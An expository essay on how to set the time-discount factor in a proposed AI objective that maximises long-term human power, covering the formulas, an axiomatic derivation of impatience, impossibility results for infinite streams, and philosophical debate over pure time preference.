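# Choosing a discount rate for future human power in AI objectives

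## Human power as an objective and what a discount rate does to it

Some researchers propose that an AI system should aim to increase human power, meaning people's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A system with that aim has to weigh power at different times. Suppose it is helping a carpenter who runs a workshop alone. It could spend the coming year preparing designs and quotes for her, so that she can take on more kinds of work right away. This is assistance. Or it could spend the year building a program that lets her prepare them herself from next year on, while she manages unaided until then. This is investment, because she gives up some power now and has more later. Which plan scores higher depends on the discount rate, which sets how much next year's power counts relative to this year's.

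### Why power and not preferences

The more familiar approach is to work out what people want and help them get it. Assistance games model this formally, with a system that starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it by interacting with them. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that this assumes a true utility function that observation can identify, while human goals change and behaviour does not uniquely determine them. Their system forms no beliefs about what anyone wants. To work out which goals each person could attain, it needs only a model of how people would act if they had a given goal and a model of how the world responds.

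Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, start from a common problem with coding assistants. An assistant suggests a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and then the programmer spends time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. They trained an assistant to write only the code that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The training does not involve guessing what program the person has in mind.

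Even if the system doesn't guess people's goals, someone still has to list the possible goals, and the power score depends on how finely that list divides them. Heitzig and Potham concede that some goals may have many more variants than others, which distorts the count and leaves room for manipulation. Their working hypothesis is that a system can be safe and useful without knowing people's actual goals. They also mention a middle course, in which the system weights each possible goal by an estimated probability that it updates from observation.

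An older measure of control leaves out goals. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats an agent's actions as a message and the state of its sensors n steps later as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information, in bits, that a sequence of n actions can carry into the later sensor state. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. An agent living in total darkness gains empowerment from being able to make a flash that it can see, whether or not the flash is useful to it. Ignoring usefulness matters when the agent is a human whom an AI system should help. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a case with four goals, seven switches and three time steps. Under the first of two policies, the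 AI system lets the person flip the switches but blocks every goal. Under the second, it freezes the switches but lets the person reach whichever goal they pursue. Channel capacity is 9 bits under the first policy and about 3.7 bits under the second, so a system maximising capacity would choose the first, even though the person can attain no goals under it. A measure based on goal attainment ranks the second policy higher, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own.

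### From one goal to long-term power

Heitzig and Potham build their objective in four stages. A goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. The first quantity is a person's capability C to attain one goal:

C = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise C = γ_h × (expected C one step later)

If the process ends before the person reaches the goal, C is 0. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted by the factor γ_h for each step it takes. This probability comes from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, so a very long menu of options can lower a person's power in this scheme, whereas a system maximising channel capacity would keep adding options.

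Individual power I combines the capabilities over all of a person's possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Someone who can choose for certain among k goals has log₂ k bits, so one bit is a reliable choice between two goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and favours reliability. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. At that value, a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives zero bits, because each outcome has capability ½ and contributes ¼, so the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Their main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits, and a person facing an even k-way lottery that they cannot influence has exactly −log₂ k bits, provided no goal holds at the outset.

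Aggregate power P combines the people alive at one moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and the least powerful dominate it. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have one bit each. Each contributes ½, so the sum is 1. If one drops to zero bits, that person's term alone becomes 1, and no gain to the other can bring the sum back down to 1. With more than one person, P can be negative.

Long-term power L is the number that the system tries to raise:

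L = −log₂ E(Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP))^ρ

Here t is the present step, u runs over the present and all later steps, and E is the expectation over possible futures. The quantity 2^(−ηP) is a disempowerment cost. At η = 1 it is 1 when aggregate power is zero, ½ at one bit, and ¼ at two bits, and it approaches zero as power grows without limit. A larger η puts more weight on spreading power evenly over time, regardless of order. The discount factor γ_r is the relative weight of a cost that falls one step later. Heitzig and Potham place it strictly between 0 and 1, and the upper limit follows from an axiom they call impatience. The exponent ρ governs aversion to uncertainty.

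With ρ = 1 the formula becomes much simpler. L is then minus the logarithm of the expected discounted sum of costs, and since minus the logarithm falls as its argument rises, making L as large as possible is the same as making that expected sum as small as possible. Write D for the expected sum. It obeys a recursion:

D(now) = 2^(−ηP(now)) + γ_r × (expected D one step later)

Planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms ordinarily use this form, and the recursion holds only for ρ = 1. This form is also the objective of the earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), where the system receives a reward equal to minus the disempowerment cost at each step and aims to raise the expected discounted total.

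In both versions, the system picks actions at random with a bias towards high L, and a parameter β_r sets the strength of the bias. It is deliberately designed not to always take the top-scoring action, because the metric will miss some aspects of power, and a system that fully maximized the metric might push those aspects to very bad levels.

### The carpenter's two years

The workshop example has one person, with ζ = 2 and ξ = η = ρ = 1, so P equals I and the cost is one divided by the number of goals she can surely attain. Only two years count, and the system leaves after the first. Each year is a closed window, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' work, so a goal counts in full if she can attain it within that year and not at all otherwise. One of her goals is always to leave the workshop as it is, which meets Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state of the world satisfy at least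 one goal. That requirement keeps individual power from falling below zero.

| Plan | Goals in year 1 | Cost in year 1 | Goals in year 2 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 4 (2 bits) | 1/4 | 2 (1 bit) | 1/2 |
| Investment | 2 (1 bit) | 1/2 | 8 (3 bits) | 1/8 |

Assistance has a total cost of 1/4 + γ_r/2 and investment one of 1/2 + γ_r/8, so the two are equal at γ_r = 2/3. With γ_r = 0.9, the costs are 0.70 for assistance and 0.61 for investment. These correspond to long-term power of 0.51 and 0.71 bits, so investment scores higher. With γ_r = 0.5 and the same carpenter and prospects, the costs are 0.50 and 0.56, so assistance scores higher.

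The soft choice rule makes this slightly less clear-cut. Heitzig and Potham set β_r to 5 in a gridworld experiment. With that value and γ_r = 0.9, the system would build the program about twice as often as it would help at once.

### Factor, rate, half-life and horizon

A discount factor γ_r gives something n steps away the weight γ_r^n. The discount rate expresses this decline in weight as a percentage per year, and it equals −ln γ_r when one step is one year. The half-life and the effective horizon are easier to picture. The half-life, ln 2 / (−ln γ_r), is the number of steps it takes for the weight to halve. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ_r), is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ_r + γ_r² + …, so a constant loss at every step forever has a discounted total of that loss times the effective horizon.

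Heitzig and Potham use this last fact to propose a constraint under which an action is permissible only if the expected discounted cost after it is at most 2^(−ηP)/(1−γ_r), the cost of holding aggregate power at its present level forever. Steps beyond the horizon still count. At γ_r = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight and later steps carry the other 37 per cent.

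| γ_r per step | Half-life | Effective horizon | Rate if a step is a year | Half-life if a step is a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 10 steps | 10.5% | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 100 steps | 1.0% | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 11.5 minutes |

These discount factors can't be interpreted without knowing how long a step is. At 0.99 per step, a weight halves in about 69 steps. If a step is a year, the system gives the power of people two generations from now about half the weight of power today. If a step is a second, the weight halves in a little over a minute, and power next year has too little weight to affect a decision. Heitzig and Potham chose 0.99 for their gridworld "to promote farsighted behavior", which is reasonable when a step is one move on a small grid, but the same factor would make a system that acts once a second extremely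 short-sighted.

It is safer to choose a yearly rate first and derive the factor from it. For a rate r and n steps a year, the factor γ_r is e^(−r/n). A rate of 1 per cent with daily steps therefore gives a factor of about 0.9999726. Rounding that to 0.9999 raises the yearly rate to about 3.7 per cent.

### Two discount factors that are easy to confuse

The objective's capability term contains a second discount factor, γ_h, which sets how much less a person's goal counts for each step its attainment is delayed. Heitzig and Potham justify a value below 1 by noting that goals can become irrelevant over time. A low γ_h makes the system concentrate on goals that people can attain soon, while a low γ_r makes it concentrate on the power that people have soon. The two are easy to confuse because the gridworld used 0.99 for both, but they can be set independently. A worked example in the 2026 paper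 combines γ_h = 0.99 with γ_r = 0, so the system gives no weight to later power.

The exponent ζ magnifies the effect of γ_h. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a goal that takes 69 steps to reach has a capability of one half, so it adds a quarter as much to the sum as a goal that already holds.

γ_h can also decide the choice between assistance and investment by itself. The closed yearly windows in the carpenter's example hid this, because they kept next year's goals out of this year's power. In the original formula those goals count today, at a reduced weight. Suppose γ_h is 0.9 per year and goals attained within the year still count in full. Under investment she has two goals this year and six more that open next year, each contributing 0.9², or 0.81. The sum is 6.86, which is 2.8 bits in place of 1. Under assistance the sum stays at 4, since the second year brings no new goals.

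Now investment has the lower cost in both years, so the system chooses it at every value of γ_r, even zero. With these numbers, this happens whenever γ_h exceeds about 0.58 per year. If a designer sets a low γ_r to keep a system focused on the present, the system may still build for the future, because present power already includes the prospect of attaining goals later.

### Three grounds for a rate above zero

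Economists have long had a formula for what goes into a discount rate. Frank Ramsey derived it in 1928 for the question of how much a nation should save, and in its usual form it reads:

discount rate = pure time preference + curvature × growth rate

Curvature measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as people have more of it. At a curvature of 1, people who are 2 per cent richer value an extra unit about 2 per cent less. The discount rate also includes a hazard rate, the yearly probability that the thing being valued ceases to exist. If survival to year n has probability e^(−hn) and pure time preference multiplies the value by e^(−dn), the product is e^(−(h+d)n), so the two rates add. As an illustration, with no pure time preference, a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent, a curvature of 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 2.1 per cent a year and the half-life is 33 years.

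Each term corresponds to a different reason for counting future human control for less:

- Pure time preference discounts later control merely because it is later.
- The hazard term discounts it because there may be nobody left to exercise it.
- The growth term discounts it because people who already have a great deal of power may gain less from a little more.

The growth term was designed for consumption and cannot be applied unchanged to power measured in bits. One important reason is that the exponent η already builds curvature into L, so a designer who also raised the discount rate to account for curvature would count the same consideration twice.

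## Which axioms force an AI system to favour earlier power

Heitzig and Potham derive their discount factor from eight axioms, T1 to T8, rather than from any of these three grounds. The axioms concern how to score a history, which is one possible sequence of aggregate power values from the present step onwards. According to their Proposition 5, any score that satisfies all eight must weight the steps by 1, γ_r, γ_r² and so on, with γ_r strictly between 0 and 1. Long-term power L combines these scores over all possible histories.

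| Axiom | Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| T1, momentism | Only the sequence of aggregate power values matters | One input per step |
| T2 | More power at any step raises the score, without jumps | Every step has positive weight |
| T3, independence | If two histories have the same power at some step, that shared value does not affect which ranks higher | A sum with one term per step |
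| T4, disempowerment focus | Adding a last state in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing | Terms approach zero as power grows |
| T5, prefix independence | Putting the same first step in front of two histories leaves their ranking as it was | One constant factor between neighbouring steps |
| T6, impatience | Moving higher power to an earlier step raises the score | The factor is below 1 |
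| T7, delay invariance | Scaling all capabilities down alike leaves the ranking as it was | Terms are linear or exponential in power |
| T8, composition additivity | For one person and one step, the powers in two unrelated situations add up | A logarithm around the sum |

### How the axioms produce a single factor

T1 to T3 are enough to prove, using a theorem by the economist Gerard Debreu, that the score must rise and fall with the sum f₁(P₁) + f₂(P₂) + f₃(P₃) + …, where each step may have its own function. At this stage the weights could follow any pattern, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4.

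T5 rules that pattern out, and the carpenter's two plans show why. Investment wins whenever the second year has more than two thirds of the first year's weight. With weights of 1 and 1/2, assistance wins. If the same two years precede both plans, the relevant weights become 1/3 and 1/4, whose ratio is 3/4, so investment wins. A system with these weights would plan today to start building the program in two years, but when the time came it would help her directly instead. T5 forbids such reversals, so the ratio of each weight to the one before it must be a constant, γ_r.

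Economists call a condition of this kind stationarity. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) points out that people's choices often violate it. Those violations prompted models in which the discount rate changes with distance in time. The condition is easier to defend for a machine that should carry out its own plans. But T5 puts no upper limit on the ratio, so a factor of 1 satisfies it, and so does 1.05, which would make later power count for more than earlier power.

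The remaining axioms concern the shape of the terms. T7 leaves the three forms listed in Proposition 5: a discounted sum of P, and two logarithms of a discounted sum of 2^(−ηP), one for negative η and one for positive η. Heitzig and Potham present positive η as a choice that makes the system even out power over time. But T4 already seems to require positive η, because under the other two forms a last state of unlimited power would add an unlimited amount to the sum instead of nothing.

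### Impatience as a separate assumption

Only T6 pushes γ_r below 1. Suppose aggregate power is x at one step and y at the next, and y is larger. T6 requires the score to rise when the two change places:

f(y) + γ_r f(x) > f(x) + γ_r f(y)

This rearranges to (1 − γ_r)(f(y) − f(x)) > 0. Since f rises with power, f(y) − f(x) is positive, so the inequality holds exactly when γ_r is below 1. Given the other axioms, T6 is therefore equivalent to the conclusion that earlier power deserves more weight, and anyone who doubts that conclusion has the same reason to doubt T6.

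Heitzig and Potham offer no argument for T6 in particular, and call the list "mostly standard except for (T7) and (T8)". Their reason for discounting delayed goals applies only to γ_h. In an appendix, they sketch a variant that first combines each person's power over time and then combines the results across people. They suggest that a person's life expectancy could inform their discount factor, which would then reflect a hazard rate rather than a preference for earlier power as such. The 2025 version has no impatience axiom and uses a discounted sum "for tractability".

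T6 is a choice about values, because tractability does not require a discount factor below 1 in the setting of the 2026 proof. The proof's worlds have finitely many states and no history returns to a state it has left, so every history ends and every sum has finitely many terms. The sum therefore exists even at γ_r = 1, and a planner can compute it by working backwards from the end.

A designer could replace T6 with indifference to order, so that swapping two neighbouring steps never changes the score. Then γ_r is exactly 1 and the score becomes:

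T = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ηP)

This has the same form as the formula for aggregate power P, with steps in place of people. For people, Heitzig and Potham impose anonymity, meaning it doesn't matter who holds which amount of power, but their axiom for steps makes position matter. If position made no difference, the carpenter's assistance plan would score 0.75 and the investment plan 0.625. Lower scores are better, so investment would lead by 0.26 bits.

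Even with T6, the axioms do not determine how impatient the system should be. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.999999 both satisfy all eight axioms, but the first would lead the system to help the carpenter now and the second would lead it to invest.

### Futures without an end

The case for a factor below 1 is stronger when histories never end. Heitzig and Potham go beyond their finite setting at least twice. Their permissibility constraint compares an action with holding power at its present level forever. An off-switch example contains an absorbing state, which a history never leaves once it enters, and the penalty for being in that state recurs at every later step. Both calculations divide by 1 − γ_r, which is impossible at γ_r = 1.

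Undiscounted costs usually add up to infinity. One bit of power forever and three bits forever both have an infinite total cost, so the sum can't rank them. The total is finite only if power keeps growing fast enough. With one person and η = ξ = 1, doubling the number of attainable goals at every step gives costs of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which add up to 1, but gaining one goal per step gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

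The economist Koopmans showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) that a few simple postulates about endless consumption programmes, including continuity, sensitivity and stationarity, imply impatience for at least some broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt and colleagues later repaired technical gaps in his analysis. In their version, every history must be exactly as good as some history with a constant level, and a sufficiently remote future must have little effect on any comparison. Where levels stay within bounds, a simpler requirement can replace the second condition: one history must rank above another if it is better at some steps and worse at none.

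These conditions imply impatience. Suppose a history H has 0 bits at the first step and 3 bits at every later one. H is worse than 3 bits forever, so it must be exactly as good as some constant level below 3, say 2.8 bits. A constant 2.9 bits is then better than H. Lowering H to 2.9 bits at every step after the thousandth makes it worse still, so the constant 2.9 bits remains better. The two histories now differ only in the first thousand steps, where H has 2.9 bits less at the first step and 0.1 bits more at each of the other 999. If all steps had equal weight, the small gains would outweigh the single loss (with η = 1, by about ten to one). The weights must therefore shrink over time, and stationarity already makes them geometric, so γ_r must be below 1.

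Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to uncertain futures, the setting L requires, and obtained stronger results about impatience than hold under certainty.

The need for a finite total is a reason to use a discount factor below 1, but it does not support a discount rate large enough to matter in practice. A rate of 0.0001 per cent a year, with a half-life of about 690,000 years, also gives a finite total whenever the costs stay bounded.

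If costs grow forever, the discount rate must exceed their growth rate. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an economy with growing endowments, in which discounting must outpace growth in utility. The same applies to Heitzig and Potham's cost when the population grows, because the sum inside P has one term per person. If everyone keeps the same individual power and η is 1, the cost rises in proportion to the number of people, so a population that grew by 1 per cent a year forever would require a discount rate above 1 per cent. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans describes a related difficulty in a growth model that gives weight to population size. Delaying the reward of an initial sacrifice further always increases utility in that model, so there is no best time to collect it.

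### Equal treatment against a single number

Koopmans's result depends on stationarity, so a less regular formula might still treat all steps alike. Later results mostly rule this out. Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) investigated which sets of axioms imply impatience. It led to a general theorem that no complete ranking of endless histories can treat all steps equally, respond to every improvement and also be continuous. Continuity here means that a change cannot make the ranking jump if its largest effect at any one step is small. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and found that equal treatment and responsiveness to every improvement still conflict if the ranking must come from giving each history a single number, as L does.

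The short proof of their result uses histories in which aggregate power at each step is either 1 bit or 2 bits. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, so that each step has its own fraction. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the history with 2 bits at exactly those steps whose fraction is below r. Let B(r) be the same history with one of its 1-bit steps raised to 2 bits. Because every improvement counts, B(r) scores higher than A(r), which leaves a gap between their scores.

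Now take a larger number s. A(s) has 2 bits at every step where A(r) does and at infinitely many others, whereas B(r) adds only one such step to those of A(r). If A(s) doesn't have 2 bits at that extra step, swapping two steps of B(r) moves it to a place where A(s) does. Equal treatment means the swap leaves the score of B(r) unchanged. A(s) is then at least as high as the rearranged B(r) at every step and higher at infinitely many, so A(s) scores above B(r).

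The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Every gap contains a fraction, so each real number between 0 and 1 would have its own fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

Discounting escapes the contradiction by giving up equal treatment, while economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion gives up the single number. It ranks one history above another if, from some step on, its running total of costs stays lower. The criterion treats steps equally, because swapping two steps makes no lasting difference to a running total, and it is sensitive, because a single improvement lowers every later total. But it can't compare every pair. Let one history have 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … bits and another 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … bits. With η = 1, the lower running total changes sides at every step, so neither history overtakes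 the other. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no numerical score can reproduce the criterion. This is a serious problem for Heitzig and Potham's system, whose soft choice rule needs numbers to calculate each action's probability.

A long-run average gives each future a number and treats all periods equally, at least where the average converges, but it is not sensitive. A future in which people control nothing for a million years and then fully recover their power would have the same average as one in which they never lose control. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring that the first period matter.

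A designer can also choose not to score every conceivable endless history. Koopmans's argument needs a sufficiently unrestricted range of streams, according to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), who write that the economist Kenneth Arrow accepted its logic "perhaps rather reluctantly". They derive an objective that treats people equally when population size is variable and uncertain. Heitzig and Potham use a much simpler restriction, finite worlds, in which a score can treat all steps equally, respond to every improvement and remain a number.

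Strict forms of inequality aversion over time are also almost always incompatible with giving endless streams a numerical score, according to Alcantud's *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*. One such form is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which counts any transfer from someone with more to someone with less as an improvement, provided it does not reverse their positions. Heitzig and Potham impose this principle across people, but their discounted score violates it across time steps. With γ_r = 0.9 and η = 1, moving a little power from now to twenty steps later raises the score only if people now have at least about 3 bits more power than people then.

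### Whether a delay changes the system's choices

A discount factor below 1 could make a system almost indifferent to disempowerment in the far future. Heitzig and Potham argue that their choice rule prevents this. The rule gives each action a value in bits, and a one-bit advantage multiplies an action's odds by 2^β_r. They claim that a delay doesn't change the ratios between action probabilities, because it subtracts the same constant from every action's value and so preserves the differences between them.

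The claim is correct if a delay shrinks every capability by a common factor. All costs then grow by a common factor, which the logarithm turns into a constant. The 2025 version requires only that the system's policy not change if some new uncertainty multiplies all goal-attainment probabilities by the same factor.

The claim fails if ordinary steps come between an action and its effects. Heitzig and Potham do not work through this case, so the figures below are calculated from their formula, with ρ = 1. Suppose γ_r is 0.9 and two actions lead to discounted costs of 2 and 4, measured from the step at which their effects begin. Both actions first lead through the same ten ordinary steps, each with a cost of 0.5. These steps add about 3.26 to both totals and multiply the later costs by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

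| Ordinary steps before the effects | Total cost, better action | Total cost, worse action | Difference | Odds at β_r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.954 | 4.651 | 0.23 bits | 2.25 to 1 |
| 50 | 4.985 | 4.995 | 0.003 bits | 1.01 to 1 |

Discounting causes only part of this loss. Shared costs enlarge both totals that the logarithm compares, so the difference would shrink even at γ_r = 1, though much more slowly, to 0.36 bits after ten steps and 0.10 bits after fifty.

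The better action still ranks first after any number of shared steps, as T5 requires, so a system that always took the top-scoring action would still choose it. But Heitzig and Potham's system uses a soft choice rule, and after fifty ordinary steps it would pick the worse action almost half the time. Restoring odds of 32 to 1 would require a β_r of about 21 after ten steps and about 1,700 after fifty. Values that high would bring the system close to the full maximisation that the soft rule is meant to prevent.

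## Moral arguments for and against pure time preference over human control

The impatience axiom is a claim about values, so a designer who adopts it needs a moral reason to give people's control less weight merely because it comes later. Most philosophers think there is no such reason. *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) defends the minority view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that his colleagues are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" pure time preference between people. Nearly all of this debate is about welfare or consumption, and some of the arguments do not apply to control.

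### The case for equal weight

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of the case against pure time preference in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907 edition). He wrote that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He allowed that effects on later people are less certain and that those people may never exist, but these uncertainties are a reason to include a hazard rate, not to care less about later people. Ramsey wrote more bluntly in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Arrow 1995, *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*).

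Applied to human control, the argument is:

1. Two people's control over their lives counts equally unless they differ in some morally relevant way.
2. Living at a later date is not in itself a morally relevant difference.
3. An AI system should therefore give equal weight to equal amounts of control at different dates, if it is equally likely to bring them about.

The dispute is mostly about the second premise. The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Lloyd quotes, compares a person's place in time with race and gender, which have no bearing on what anyone deserves or needs. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) and an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit tries to explain why discounting nevertheless seems reasonable. Distance in time often accompanies things that do matter, such as how reliable a prediction is or how rich people will be. A planner can weigh each of these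 directly. None of them changes by a fixed percentage every year, so a constant discount rate is a poor substitute.

Tyler Cowen and Parfit's *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) describes someone who learns at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. A discount rate that looks modest can make that trade count as worthwhile. With η = ξ = ρ = 1, the cost at each step is the sum of 2^(−I) over people, so the rate converts directly into numbers of people. At 1 per cent a year, one person who falls from one bit to zero for a year now counts as much as 2.7 people who suffer the same loss in 100 years, or 148 people in 500 years. Over the roughly 2,000 years since Cleopatra, the ratio is about 485 million to one. At 3 per cent, it reaches 3.3 million to one after 500 years.

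Some public policies are inconsistent with such ratios. Arrow points out that rules for nuclear waste often require a very small chance of rupture over ten thousand years, which makes sense only with virtually no discounting.

### Closeness in time as a ground for partiality

Lloyd's main evidence against the second premise is a thought experiment. A woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker can stop one of two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save the 5,000. If they discount at a constant rate, that rate must be at least 0.26 per cent a year.

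Such intuitions might come from a failure of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that people who discount the future have a defective "telescopic faculty", and psychologists have since found that people often imagine a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event today. Lloyd replies that this explains impatience about one's own life better than the bunker case. Both towns are full of strangers, and if little changes in seventy years, the towns are about equally easy to imagine. The reply is reasonable, but people may also doubt that a missile due in seventy years will fire. Shane Frederick, who ran a survey on saving lives at different dates, raised a similar doubt about his own results.

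Even if the intuition is sound, it may not justify a discount factor. Lloyd claims that closeness in time strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save, not that a nearer death is worse. He argues by analogy with the special obligations that many philosophers think we have to family, friends and fellow citizens. Since L measures how good a history is, someone can accept Lloyd's view and still think that one bit of control in seventy years is worth as much as one bit now. Lloyd's view would then support a separate rule about whom the system must help first, with γ_r left at 1.

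Other philosophers treat time as a proxy for how close a relationship is. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers "discounting for kinship", in which a generation gives more weight to its close descendants than to its remote ones. He argues that the apparent limitations of this idea largely disappear in decisions that concern the global community as a whole, such as climate policy. The title comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. In a talk on the same subject, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen recalls that Stern described partiality between generations as the only ethical argument for pure time preference "that has some traction".

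One of Parfit's two objections to discounting future people because we have weaker ties to them is that those ties don't weaken at a constant rate. At 1 per cent a year, people 600 years from now count for 37 per cent as much as people 500 years from now, although our ties to the two groups are almost equally close. Lloyd agrees that such discounting is plausible only if the weights level off somewhere above zero. With any constant γ_r below 1, they keep falling towards zero.

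Parfit also objected that special ties may excuse giving extra benefits to one's own children but not inflicting grave harm on strangers. Mogensen responds to both objections. The second seems especially strong when applied to control. A community might reasonably ask an AI system to spend the year assisting its own members instead of investing for people centuries away. Kinship seems much less able to excuse a plan that left those later people with no choices at all.

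### Whether equal weight demands too much

In a companion lecture to the better-known *Discounting, morality, and gaming* (1999), Arrow finds equal treatment of generations reasonable in itself but concludes that pure time preference must be positive. He first restates Koopmans's reasoning as a problem about saving. If only the first generation can invest, each unit it gives up produces a small permanent income, and infinitely many generations count equally, then the first generation should give up more no matter how much it has already given up.

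That opportunity is artificial, as Arrow admits, so he also considers a model in which every generation can invest and yearly output is a fixed fraction α of the capital stock. Ramsey had shown that without pure time preference the best savings rate in this model is 1/θ, whatever the value of α, where θ is the curvature from the discount rate formula. Arrow cites estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, which implies saving two thirds of income or more. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and very tentatively suggests a pure rate of about 1 per cent. Joseph Heath objects more broadly in *Climate Ethics* (2017) that a zero rate, taken literally, has "either absurd or extremely radical implications".

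But a pure rate of 1 per cent doesn't lower the best savings rate much. With a pure rate d, the best savings rate in the same model is (1 − d/α)/θ. The table assumes that α is 5 per cent.

| Curvature θ | Savings rate, d = 0 | Savings rate, d = 1% | Savings rate, d = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 10% |

At a curvature of 1.5, people still save more than half their income under Arrow's rate. A rate of 3 per cent brings saving down to a more familiar level, but then one person's loss now counts as much as the same loss to 3.3 million people in 500 years. A curvature of 4 reduces saving by about as much with no time preference.

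The problem also arises for human power. For one person with η = 1, the disempowerment cost corresponds to a θ of 2. If attainable goals could grow like capital, which is a strong assumption, an undiscounted system would have every generation forgo half of the goals open to it. With ξ = 1, θ is generally 1 + η, so at η = 3 the share falls to a quarter. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution of power between time points as a possible effect of their objective but leave open whether it is undesirable.

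Parfit answered the argument from sacrifice by saying that we can believe no generation has to give up more than a certain amount without believing that later people matter less. This seems right, because a discount rate reduces the weight of later people even when helping them would require almost no sacrifice from present people, whereas a limit on sacrifice applies only when the sacrifice would be large. A designer can set such a limit directly, for instance by ruling out plans that push anyone's present power below some minimum.

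### Deferring to the time preference people have

A designer might prefer not to settle the moral question and instead use the time preference people already have. This is close to normal practice in economics. The economist John Leahy observes that public policy analyses usually assume that the right social discount rate is the private one.

People's time preference regarding others is hard to determine, however. In Frederick's survey, which Lloyd discusses in some detail, respondents said how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Yet 64 per cent of respondents also judged a death from pollution in 100 years to be as bad as one next year, which implies a rate of zero. Lloyd's explanation is that people can think two deaths equally bad and still think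 the duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger. If so, the answer about pollution deaths is the relevant one for a score such as L.

Private impatience is no better as a guide. In a survey by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, which Lloyd cites, people who were more impatient about their own lives discounted less when they judged public policies. Michael Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation between private impatience and support for four future-oriented policies. So an AI system can't infer how much weight someone would give to other people's futures from the choices they make about their own.

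Robinson's *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* also discusses a democratic case for deference, which holds that if citizens discount the future, a government that overrides them is imposing its own values. Parfit replied that this addresses whether a government may overrule its voters, not how much the voters ought to care about later people. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2010) also points out that environmental damage may fall most heavily on future people, who take no part in today's democratic decisions.

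The democratic case has a further weakness when applied to control. We defer to people because they have a claim to decide matters that affect them, and people in 500 years will have the same claim over their own lives. If present voters give little weight to later people's control, they use this principle to reduce what later people can decide for themselves.

### Liberty and compensation

Economists commonly argue that a future loss matters less because later people will be richer. Sen (1982), in *Approaches to the Choice of Discount Rates for Social Cost Benefit Analysis*, objects that this reasoning fails when the loss is one of liberty. He likens lasting pollution to oppression of the people who will have to live with it, and holds that making them richer does not cancel the harm. If a man locks his neighbour in a room and pays money into her bank account, she can still object to being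 locked in, however much he pays.

Sen's argument rules out giving future people's loss of liberty less weight because they will be richer. That reason belongs to the growth term of the discount rate, so the argument does not rule out pure time preference. Someone could agree that no amount of money makes up for lost control and still hold that the loss counts 1/148 as much if it happens in 500 years. Ruling out that view too requires the premise that a right protects people equally whenever they live. This is a version of the second premise in the argument for equal weight, but it may be harder to reject for rights than for welfare. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. It seems odd to say that this child has a weaker complaint than one who steps on the glass tomorrow.

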